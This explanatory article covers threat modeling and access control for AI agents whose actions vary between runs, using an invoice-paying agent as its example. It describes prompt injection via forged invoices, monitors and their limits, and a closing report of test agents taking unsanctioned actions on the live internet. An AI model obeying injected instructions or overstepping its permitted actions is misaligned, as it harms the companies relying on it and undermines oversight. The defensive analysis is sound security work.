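# Threat modeling for AI agents whose actions vary from run to run

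## Access control, reference monitors and AI agents: the background

Threat modeling means working out, before a system goes into use, what an attacker or an accident could do to it, which safeguards would help, and how much danger would remain. It draws on older theory about access control, the rules that set which users and programs may read or change which data. Engineers developed both for programs whose code they can read and which do the same thing each time they receive the same input.

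An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop until the task is finished. For example, it might search a mailbox, read the results, and then look something up in a database. Its behaviour is stochastic, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions, each with some probability. Some claims about an agent's security are therefore about how often something happens.

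Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. Suppliers email invoices to a mailbox. The agent opens each one, compares it with a register of known suppliers, and submits a payment by sending an amount and an account number to a payment service. The company is the agent's principal, the party on whose authority the agent makes its requests. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, here from opening an invoice to the final action.

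### Who may do what

The usual way to write down the permissions in such a system is an access control matrix, a table stating which operations each subject may perform on each object. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the idea an early general form. Subjects (Lampson's word was "domains") are whatever can act, such as users and running programs. Objects are whatever needs protecting, such as files, devices and other programs. Each cell holds the rights that one subject has over one object. For the invoice system, a small matrix might look like this:

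| | Invoice mailbox | Supplier register | Payment service | Payment log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | read | read, write | submit | read |
| Payment agent | read | read | submit | |
| Supplier | send | | | |

An empty cell means no access. The supplier can put a message in the mailbox and do nothing else, and the agent can submit payments but cannot edit the register. The agent's right to submit payments applies whether an invoice is genuine or forged, and no cell records the difference.

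Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. A subject that does not own an object can pass on a right to it only if that right carries a "copy flag". Without this restriction, a buggy program could give its access away to anyone, and an agent that can start other agents raises the same concern. Since most cells in a large matrix are empty, real systems store it in pieces. An access control list belongs to an object and records who may use it. A capability belongs to a subject and works like an unforgeable ticket to one object.

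A table of permissions has no effect unless something enforces it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed enforcement for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. Anderson's panel proposed basing the design on a reference monitor, a component that checks every access against the authorised ones, and set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof. It must run on every access, because any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", since otherwise there would be no grounds for certifying it.

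The report applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to use a disk or a printer, the program had to go through the system's supervisor, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the design failed the second requirement. If the supervisor was counted as part of the monitor, the design failed the third requirement instead, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson also did not accept attempted break-ins as a substitute for analysis. According to the report, if testers try to get in and fail, one can conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

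The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim that the payment agent cannot edit the supplier register, the TCB contains the register's access check, the operating system underneath and the hardware. The language model is outside the TCB because the check refuses the edit whatever the model outputs. Other claims depend on the model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a monitor correctly denies access 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent. They call building provable defences on such a TCB challenging and "perhaps impossible", though researchers disagree about how far the classical security models still apply.

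Least privilege is the rule that each subject should hold only the rights its task requires. The developer of a phone app knows the task in advance and can list the permissions at installation, but an agent often gets its task as a sentence of ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent needs only enough access to the user's session to reach that page and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose the right to write, and something has to make that change safely when the agent's working text already contains material from strangers. The invoice agent's rights are easier to set because its job is the same every day.

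Even with a correct matrix and a sound monitor, a program can misuse rights it properly holds. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

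Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission to write in the directory, and could not state which one a given write relied on. Hardy's remedy was to have the user give the compiler a capability, which both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no such capability to give.

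The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier has no right to submit payments but does write the invoice, which contains an account number. If the agent pays whatever account the invoice names, an outsider is directing payments with the company's authority. An engineer could have found the compiler's flaw by examining every situation in which it wrote a file, and a single well-chosen test would have exposed it. A single test may miss the agent's flaw, because the agent may pay the wrong account on one run and query the invoice on the next.

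### How an agent picks its next action

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes the loop compactly. At step $t$ the runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, formats the history so far and the descriptions of the available tools into an input $x_t$. The model samples an output $y_t$ from a probability distribution $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The runtime then interprets that output as an action, which either calls a tool or ends the task. The result of a tool call joins the history and becomes part of the next input.

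The model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens. Suppose the agent is about to name its tool and the only possible tokens are "pay", with a score of 5, and "flag", with a score of 3. At $T = 1$ the agent has an 88 percent chance of paying the invoice and a 12 percent chance of flagging it. At $T = 0.5$ the chances are 98 percent and 2 percent. At $T = 0$ the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

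Often the alternatives are synonyms, and it hardly matters which one the model samples. But every token becomes input for the next, and a different tool call gives the model a different result. If a run has 20 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a departure that matters, the run stays on its usual course with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent, so nearly one run in five departs from it.

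### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding should remove chance from a model's output, but in practice it does not. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each small amount rounds away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues, repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and gets answers that match to the last bit. This result shows that a common explanation for the variation is incomplete, namely that the chip's many parallel units finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time.

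The main cause is that the load on a server varies, and the batch size varies with it, which Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, picks out as the key point. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, reports that the batch size affects how the chip splits long sums into blocks. That changes the order of addition, and with it the final digits. Someone who submits the same invoice twice can't control the batch size, because it depends on other users' requests.

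Those final digits matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, model the effect as a small disturbance of the probabilities that can change which token ranks first. They propose measuring it as a "background temperature," which is roughly the temperature at which an ideal system without the disturbance would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal zero, averaged over server conditions. Once one token changes, the rest of the text can diverge. In *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, msuiche recounts that Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different outputs, all of which agreed for the first 102 tokens. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, models that reason at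 length before answering are especially exposed, since an early rounding difference can cascade into a different chain of thought.

Engineers can fix the batch problem by rewriting the chip's routines so that sums come out the same at any batch size. SGLang offers a mode that does this, but it is slower and operators have to switch it on. Prefix caching, in which a server reuses earlier computations when a new request begins with the same text as an old one, can also make runs differ. Agents benefit greatly from it because they resend their whole history at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested its effect in 80 multi-turn tool-use episodes at temperature zero, with a fixed seed and one request at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token with caching off, but turning it on changed the output of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in 37.4 percent of episodes at 16-bit precision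 and in 82.5 percent for a version compressed to four bits.

A run that takes a different course is not necessarily worse. On a separate set of school arithmetic problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state, the server produced exactly the same output. But the state of the cache is not part of the request, so the request alone does not determine the output. In *Randomness in large language models*, Vilhuber (2026) adds a cause that customers cannot control, silent model updates by the provider, and advises researchers to treat outputs as draws from a distribution.

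Even perfect repeatability would improve security less than one might hope. An attacker can change a few words in an invoice, and the model may act differently on the new version.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation together in current models. Its 544 questions are easy for people (one involves counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them) and come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family.

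That figure shows that a model can score high on one try and still be much less consistent, even on simple tasks. It doesn't estimate error rates in office work, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong, and the exam involves no tools. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which matters when giving an agent scanned invoices.

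### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content an agent reads, to change what the agent does. An attacker might add small print to a forged invoice, telling automated readers that the supplier has changed banks and that payment to the new account is due today. Stripping out every instruction is not a workable defence, because agents legitimately need some of them, such as those in a tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish injections from legitimate instructions by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They compare the problem to web pages that load code from third parties. A browser can usually tell which address a script came from, and it confines the script to a sandbox. Current agents have no dependable version of either protection. An injection that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next, so its danger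 depends partly on how many attempts the attacker gets.

### What threat modeling produces

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* describes a structured method for finding and addressing risks before they become failures or attacks. The analyst first lists what needs protecting, including intangibles such as users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. The analyst then maps the system as it actually runs, showing how the software assembles the prompt, which tools and memory the agent can reach, where outside data enters, and where a person gives approval. Finally, the analyst works through ways of misusing the system, judges their likelihood and impact, and designs safeguards into the architecture. A first draft for the invoice agent might read as follows.

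| Part of the threat model | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Assets | The company's money; the supplier register; the payment log |
| Adversaries | A fraudster who can email the mailbox; a dishonest supplier |
| Threats | Payment of a forged invoice; payment of a genuine invoice to the wrong account |
| Controls | The access check on the register; a cap on payments; human approval of some of them |
| Remaining risk | Wrongful payments that get past the controls, and what they cost |

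The last row is the hardest to fill in because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. With a conventional program, an analyst can often follow the code from the input to the payment and mark a threat as open or closed. Microsoft lists non-determinism among the main difficulties with AI systems because it rules out reasoning from a single execution path. The entry for forged invoices therefore has to be a probability, stated with the model, tools, kind of forgery and number of tries it applies to.

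## Finding which security claims depend on the agent's behaviour

Some security claims about the invoice system hold whatever the agent does, so their entries in the threat model don't need probabilities. An analyst who separates these claims out early has much less to measure later.

The agent in the example handles 500 invoices a day, which makes 125,000 runs over a year of 250 working days. It can propose payments and changes to a supplier's bank details. Proposed payments go to the payment service, which checks them and sends the money. Proposed changes to bank details go to the finance manager, who is still the only person who can write to the supplier register. The company can't ignore emails about bank details, because suppliers do change banks, but a fraudster can send such an email too.

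### Sorting the claims

An analyst can describe the agent as a probability distribution over actions. Let $h$ be the history of a run, meaning everything the agent has read and done so far, and let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the agent requests action $a$ next. Let $M(h)$ be the set of actions that the monitor allows after that history, and let $X$ be the set of harmful actions in question, such as payments above a fixed cap.

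Some claims have the form "no permitted action does X":

$$M(h) \cap X = \varnothing \quad \text{for every history } h$$

The distribution $\pi$ does not appear in this formula, so the claim, if true, holds whether the agent is careful, confused or following a fraudster's every instruction.

Other claims have the form "the agent will not do X, although it may". The monitor permits some action in $X$, and the claim concerns how often the agent requests one:

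$$p_X = \Pr\big[\,a_t \in M(h_t) \cap X \ \text{at some step } t\,\big]$$

This is a failure probability, the chance that one run ends in a specified harmful action under stated conditions. It depends on both $\pi$ and what the agent reads, so a fraudster's email can raise it. Even a small probability matters at this volume, because if the agent wrongly paid one invoice in 100,000, the company would expect 1.25 wrongful payments a year.

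The safe assumption is that the agent could request any action. The softmax formula gives every token some chance of coming next, because $e^{z_i/T}$ is always greater than zero, so in principle there is no class of actions that the agent may take but never would. Some serving software cuts off the least likely tokens, but nobody can list in advance which actions that excludes for every possible invoice.

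A quick test is to ask whether the claim would still hold if the fraudster, not the model, chose every action the agent takes.

| Claim about the invoice system | If the fraudster chose every action | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot edit the supplier register | Still true | The register's access check |
| No single payment exceeds the cap | Still true | The payment service |
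| Bank details change only after the finance manager approves | Still true | The register's access check |
| The agent pays only genuine invoices | False | The agent's behaviour |
| The agent proposes new bank details only when the supplier has asked | False | The agent's behaviour |
| The company pays every genuine invoice by its due date | False | The agent's behaviour |

The access check guarantees only that the finance manager approves each change. The manager may still approve a change that isn't genuine, because people, like agents, make mistakes at some rate.

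The company also wants to claim that payments go only to accounts in the register. This important claim is missing from the table because its place there depends on the design. If the agent looks up the supplier and compares the account numbers itself, the claim depends on the agent's behaviour. If the payment service compares them and refuses a mismatch, the claim holds whatever the agent does. A security document might describe both designs with the same sentence, so the analyst has to ask which component compares the numbers.

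Instructions are another common source of confusion. A line in the agent's prompt that reads "never pay an unregistered account" changes $\pi$ but not $M$, and the same is true of training. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if developers "train the model to never do X", the result holds only with some probability, which varies with the inputs and the context.

### Fixing the random seed

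Software generates its random draws from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, model, text and server state, the agent repeats its run step by step. This helps an investigator work out why the company paid a particular forged invoice, but fixing the seed does not turn the probabilities into certainties.

Fixing the seed makes the agent a fixed function from text to actions, but no one can read that function off the model's parameters, so the only way to learn how the agent will handle an invoice is to run it. Each of the year's 125,000 invoices is a new input. Suppose the agent pays 1 percent of forgeries when the seed varies. With a fixed seed, it would still pay roughly 1 percent of a large and varied set, but it would pay the same ones each time. A fraudster would gain nothing by resending a rejected email, but a wording that worked once would work every time until someone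 changed the model or the seed.

### What access control theory covers

Claims that hold whatever the agent does need something to enforce them, and monitors cannot enforce every kind of rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor sees only the run in front of it, and only the part that has already happened. Three conditions follow for any rule it can enforce:

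- The rule must judge each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- If the start of a run already breaks the rule, no later step may repair it, because the program might stop before that step.
- Any violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file. A similar rule for the invoice agent could forbid a payment to a supplier in any run in which the agent has also proposed new bank details for that supplier.

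Access control meets all three conditions. So does the claim about due dates, because a missed date shows up within a single run and no later step can undo it. But this kind of monitor cannot enforce the due-date claim, because it can only block actions. It cannot make the agent pay or keep the due date from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The company would need another safeguard, such as a clerk who takes over any invoice still open a week before it is due.

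Such a monitor also cannot enforce a limit on a probability. "The agent pays a forged invoice in at most one run in 10,000" is a statement about the whole collection of runs, and no single run breaks it. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that lowers the probability, such as refusing every payment to an unregistered account, though this blocks some honest suppliers. Schneider describes the same substitution for information flow, where monitors enforce a stronger rule than their designers want.

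The monitor also has to recognise every form the forbidden action can take. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it, and that the rule must cover them all. A rule about payments misses refunds if the payment service issues them through a separate function.

All this assumes a fixed table of permissions, but permissions can change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (*Protection in Operating Systems*, 1976) asked whether one can tell in advance that a right will never reach a cell of the access control matrix that did not already have it. In their model, subjects change the matrix through commands. Each command checks for certain rights and then carries out basic operations, such as entering a right in a cell or creating a new subject.

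They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system of this kind. Their proof builds a permission system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape. Ownership links each subject to the next, while other rights record the symbol in the cell and the machine's state. A particular right appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for every machine.

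This result does not stop anyone from proving a particular system safe, and Harrison and colleagues wrote that it "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but considered such systems too restricted to be interesting. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the original paper, one in the proof of how hard the restricted case is.

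The model leaves open which command comes next, because accesses and changes of privilege happen in an unpredictable order in real systems. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing the "reliable" subjects, those trusted not to give rights away, before running the analysis. In the invoice system, an analyst could remove the finance manager but would have to leave the agent in. The answer is then easy, because the agent can neither grant rights nor create subjects, so its row of the matrix never grows. The analysis would have to be redone if the agent could start helper agents and hand them tools.

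### Three places for a random component

The invoice agent makes requests, and a separate, conventional component approves or denies them. Designers also use language models to write the policy or to make these decisions, and the two uses go wrong in different ways.

When the random component only makes requests, the monitor's limits hold, and the remaining risk is that the agent misuses rights it properly has, as with Hardy's compiler. *Kairos* (2026), a design that forces all of an agent's outside effects through a small set of channels, assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial. It still guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor and that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. These guarantees hold whatever the monitor decides, so they don't cover whether its decisions are good.

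When a model writes the policy, the monitor may enforce the wrong rules. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, blocks calls that break the policy even if the agent proposes them deliberately, but its monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. Correct rules can also rely on bad data. If an attacker has altered the directory of addresses that a rule uses, the monitor approves the wrong address.

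Suppose the company had a model draft its payment policy, and the draft left out the rule that the account must match the register. All 125,000 runs would then have the same gap, and the monitor would report no violations. The company can prevent this with fairly little effort if the model drafts the policy once and a person reads it and locks it before the first invoice arrives, so that the policy can't vary after that.

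A general-purpose assistant can't use fixed permissions, because the permissions it needs change with the task. The model then generates a new policy for each task, so the policy can also vary from run to run. If the model has already read emails from strangers, those emails can influence both the policy and the actions the model requests.

When a model decides which requests to allow, the limits on those requests hold only with some probability. If a classifier judges whether an account number matches the register, it becomes a random component of the trusted computing base, and the claim that payments go only to registered accounts holds only as often as the classifier is right.

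### The dispute over a probabilistic trusted computing base

Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defences may be impossible when the trusted computing base, the set of components a system's security relies on, can behave differently from run to run. They compare the problem to the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running stored data as a program. Memory protection relies on the bit working every time, and it is hard to imagine building the same protection on a bit that only usually works.

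Besides the errors an attacker can exploit, they point out that nobody can prove a language model will always apply a policy correctly. They also note that a model represents its input as continuous quantities, not as a fixed set of instructions with clear boundaries. Attackers can therefore use optimisation methods to search for text that looks harmless but causes a violation. This is the most serious of their reasons, because the error rate on emails a fraudster has worked on may be far higher than the rate measured on ordinary emails.

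Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) go further in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, and call static access control "structurally incapable" of governing probabilistic agents. For their proof, they imagine an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary Turing machine on a given input and to delete the computer's root directory if and only if the machine halts. A verifier that could always tell whether such an agent was safe would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

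The proof concerns predicting what an agent will request, which a monitor does not need to do. It can refuse a request to delete the directory when the agent makes it. The proof also does not depend on chance or on language models, since an ordinary program can also simulate a Turing machine. Operating systems have confined such programs for decades without being able to predict what they will do.

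Shi and colleagues make a better point with one of their examples. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, so a table of permissions cannot separate the two uses. They propose comparing an estimate of trust in the agent's current state with the riskiness of the action, then allowing the action, asking a person or refusing, depending on the ratio. If a model supplies the trust estimate, the decision includes a probabilistic component, which is where Christodorescu and colleagues see the greatest difficulty.

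Several agent monitoring systems from 2026 assume as much hostility from an agent as Anderson's panel did from a user's program. *Right to History* (2026) keeps agents outside the TCB because they are non-deterministic, nobody can formally verify them, and their output may be arbitrary. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, assumes the attacker can issue any command. *APPA* (2026) labels data by who may read it and how far to trust it, and its rules about labels hold regardless of the model's behaviour.

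This counters the claim that access control cannot govern agents, but not the doubts of Christodorescu and colleagues about systems that rely on the model. They themselves recommend deterministic checks outside the model, so the two positions are compatible.

Treating the agent as hostile also leaves a good deal unprotected. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes nothing about how the model reasons, but it assumes that the policy captures what the user wants, so its guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. The invoice agent must be able to spend the company's money to be useful, so a system can't block its access entirely, as it could block the hostile program in Anderson's study from secret files.

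The monitor also has to check actions at a point where their meaning is clear. Christodorescu and colleagues note that it is hard to write a sensible policy for the clicks and keystrokes of an agent operating a web browser. They favour checking the messages the browser sends to the website. The invoice agent is simpler to check because each proposal to the payment service states an amount and an account number.

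*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that makes mistakes. It calculates an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks the policy when the facts behind the monitor's decision are uncertain. Mihai Christodorescu and Somesh Jha worked on both this paper and the earlier one that said such defences may be impossible.

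In one example, an agent tries to send text based on two earlier messages to an outside service. The policy forbids this if either message refers to a certain company. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the other, so a monitor that checks each against a threshold of 0.5 allows the action. But the probability that at least one message refers to the company is about 0.59 if the two are independent ($1 - 0.55 \times 0.75$), and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not ($0.45 + 0.25$). The method doesn't assume independence unless the engineer specifies it, so a monitor using the method would block the action.

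The limit is a mathematical guarantee, so a defence can be provable even with a probabilistic component. The guarantee depends on the assumption that attackers cannot change the error rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this assumption could be justified if the uncertain tool receives input only from trusted sources, or if it is robust to the changes an attacker can make. They leave it to others to check whether either condition holds.

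The assumption is reasonable for a tool that reads the company's own records. But when a classifier looks for signs of forgery in an invoice, the fraudster writes the input. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt the assumption in that case, and their pessimism still applies.

### Separating the attacker's choices from chance

The invoice agent's failure probability combines uncertainty about the model's sampling with uncertainty about what the fraudster will send. *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) deals with a similar mixture in secure systems that make random choices. It represents a system as a set of trees, one for each way the adversary might behave, with a probability on each branch. It assigns no probability to the adversary's choice among the trees.

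The same separation works for the invoice agent. An analyst can estimate a failure probability for each kind of forgery and take the highest. An average over last year's fraudulent emails would be a poor predictor of next year's failure rate, because fraudsters who learn which forgeries work will send more of them.

Gray and Syverson were mainly concerned with leaks of secret information. Noninterference is the requirement that nothing an outsider observes depends on the secrets. Many earlier versions of this idea could miss leaks that work through probabilities, for example by asking only whether the same observations remained possible. In 1991 Gray proposed a stricter version, probabilistic noninterference, which Gray and Syverson restate. Take any two ways, $A$ and $A'$, in which the components with access to secrets might behave, while the outsider's own behaviour stays the same. Every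 event $e$ that the outsider can observe must then have the same probability:

$$\mu_A(e) = \mu_{A'}(e)$$

Suppose the supplier register contains a private note that the company plans to drop a supplier. The supplier sees only whether each of its invoices is paid at once or sent to a person for review. Both outcomes are possible with or without the note, so there is no leak under a definition that considers only which outcomes are possible. But if the note makes the agent send 30 percent of the supplier's invoices for review instead of 10 percent, a supplier with 50 invoices would see about 15 reviews instead of 5 and could guess that something had changed.

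Gray and Syverson call their condition an ideal and accept that real systems are too complex to meet it and still do their work. For the private note, a simpler solution is to give the agent no right to read the notes. They then cannot affect its choices, and the claim no longer depends on the agent's behaviour.

### Security relative to an agent that ignores injections

Noninterference does not suit prompt injection, because a useful agent has to let outsiders influence it. The invoice agent, for example, is supposed to pay the amount a supplier writes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor. The reference agent's model reads untrusted text as data but never obeys instructions in it. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks beyond those of the reference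 agent.

In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant has permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The assistant also sends the calendar in response to an email that contains the instruction "send your calendar" but doesn't request a meeting. This counts as secure because the attacker could have learned the same thing by requesting a meeting. If an email makes the assistant include a password-reset code, that counts as a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

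Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that one defence works for any model, within stated limits on how injections behave. The defence is a monitor that withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. This suits an agent that only summarises emails, but not the invoice agent, which has to propose a payment after reading the invoice. The comparison would not reveal this problem, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and would also stop paying. Dongol notes that a monitor which refuses everything is trivially secure by this definition, so one has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

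For payments, the more useful version is Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), which concerns what an attacker can cause rather than what the attacker can learn. Its main example is an agent asked to pay an invoice from Bob. The reference agent makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice. If an injection makes the real agent pay a further £1,000 to an attacker, Mallory, the agent fails, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. But if the injection makes the agent pay Mallory instead of Bob, the agent passes, because an invoice naming Mallory as the payee would have had the same effect on the reference agent.

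The company would hardly accept this second result, but it shows that the fault lies in the plan, which is to pay whoever the invoice names. No improvement in the model's resistance to injection would fix that. If the plan takes the account number from the supplier register instead, the reference agent pays only registered accounts. An injection that diverts money to an unregistered account then counts as a failure of the real agent, and the payment service can block the payment.

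The definition applies only if the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it does not cover an agent whose model freely chooses every tool call. The company could meet this condition by fixing the steps for an ordinary invoice and using the model only to read the invoice.

The verdicts are also pass or fail. Dongol lets the attacker choose how the model behaves, which covers the worst case and makes probabilities unnecessary. An agent that obeys an injection to pay twice therefore fails whether it does so in one run out of ten or one in ten million, although the difference matters considerably to a company that processes 125,000 invoices a year.

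Changes of bank details remain the hardest case. The reference agent is supposed to propose a change when a supplier writes to ask for one, and it would do the same for a convincing forgery, even one with no hidden instructions. If the finance manager approves the change, the fraudster's account enters the register, and the payment service will then accept that account.

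## Listing threats when the same input can lead to different actions

If the finance manager might approve a forged change of bank details, the company needs to know how many forgeries the agent will pass on to the manager. An analyst collects figures like this in a threat register, a table with one row for each harmful action the agent could take within its permissions. Each row lists the action's probability and what that probability leaves out.

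### Filling in a row

The analyst begins with the claims that rest on the agent's behaviour and writes down the action that would break each one. The claim that the agent pays only genuine invoices gives the row "submits payment for a forged invoice". The wording has to be narrow enough that someone with the logs could decide whether it happened. The analyst then records six things about the action:

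- what triggers it, such as a forged email, a confusing but honest invoice, or an update to the model
- its probability per run when the trigger is present, with the model, prompt and tools that the figure applies to
- the number of runs a year in which the trigger is present
- who controls retries, which may be an outsider, the company's own software or the agent itself
- whether failures are linked, so that one makes others more likely
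- whether anyone can undo the harm, and how soon they would have to act

Multiplying the probability by the number of runs a year gives the expected number of harmful actions a year. The last three entries help the analyst judge when this estimate is misleading. If a fraudster controls retries, the number of runs can jump from one week to the next. If failures are linked, a company that expects one a month may see none for two years and then 24 in a day. If nobody can undo the harm, even one harmful action may be too many.

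The probability should describe what the agent requests before any outside check or reviewer intervenes, so the company can see how much each safeguard lowers it. If nobody has measured it yet, the analyst enters a guess and marks it as one.

### What existing methods cover

STRIDE is a common way to find threats. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s (Bishop Fox, *Taking Maestro in Stride*). The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data flows through the system, marks the boundaries between parts with different levels of trust, and looks for each kind of threat at each boundary. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applies STRIDE to the software that runs agents, at the points where it turns input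 it doesn't control into something privileged. In the invoice system, this happens when a stranger's email becomes a request to pay.

STRIDE helps an analyst find rows for the register, but it provides no probabilities, and some rows don't fit its categories. If the agent pays an honest supplier twice, nobody has impersonated anyone or tampered with anything. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a method designed for agents, adds a helpful step in which the analyst maps the places where components that vary, such as language models, meet components that don't, such as databases. For the invoice agent, the most important of these is the payment service. Bishop Fox, a security company, expects analysts to use both methods and to treat an agent as a potential insider threat.

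Risk managers have traditionally ranked threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises against this for systems at massive scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones.

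Including the number of runs in the multiplication is a simpler way to solve the problem of scale. At 125,000 runs a year, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once every eight years. A better reason to put impact first is that an attacker can change the probability and the number of runs, but not the cap on a payment.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) still recommends STRIDE and adds three measures that don't require probabilities. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can access or do. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If nobody reviews the invoice agent's ordinary payments and nothing limits their total, its maximum completed effect is 500 payments at the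 cap every day until somebody notices, rather than a single payment.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, pays more attention to where a failure starts. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) names prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools as the main attack routes. It also includes harm without an attacker, which happens when an agent carries out a harmless request in a way the user did not intend. The forum calls for standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking them, which would supply a probability that is now only a guess in most registers.

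None of these three documents treats control over retries as a separate question. OpenAI's comes closest, as it lists "runaway or cascading execution" and recommends putting enforceable limits on it.

### Harm with no attacker: the AISI incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine affected runs all used Mythos 5, as its developer, Anthropic, confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

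| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

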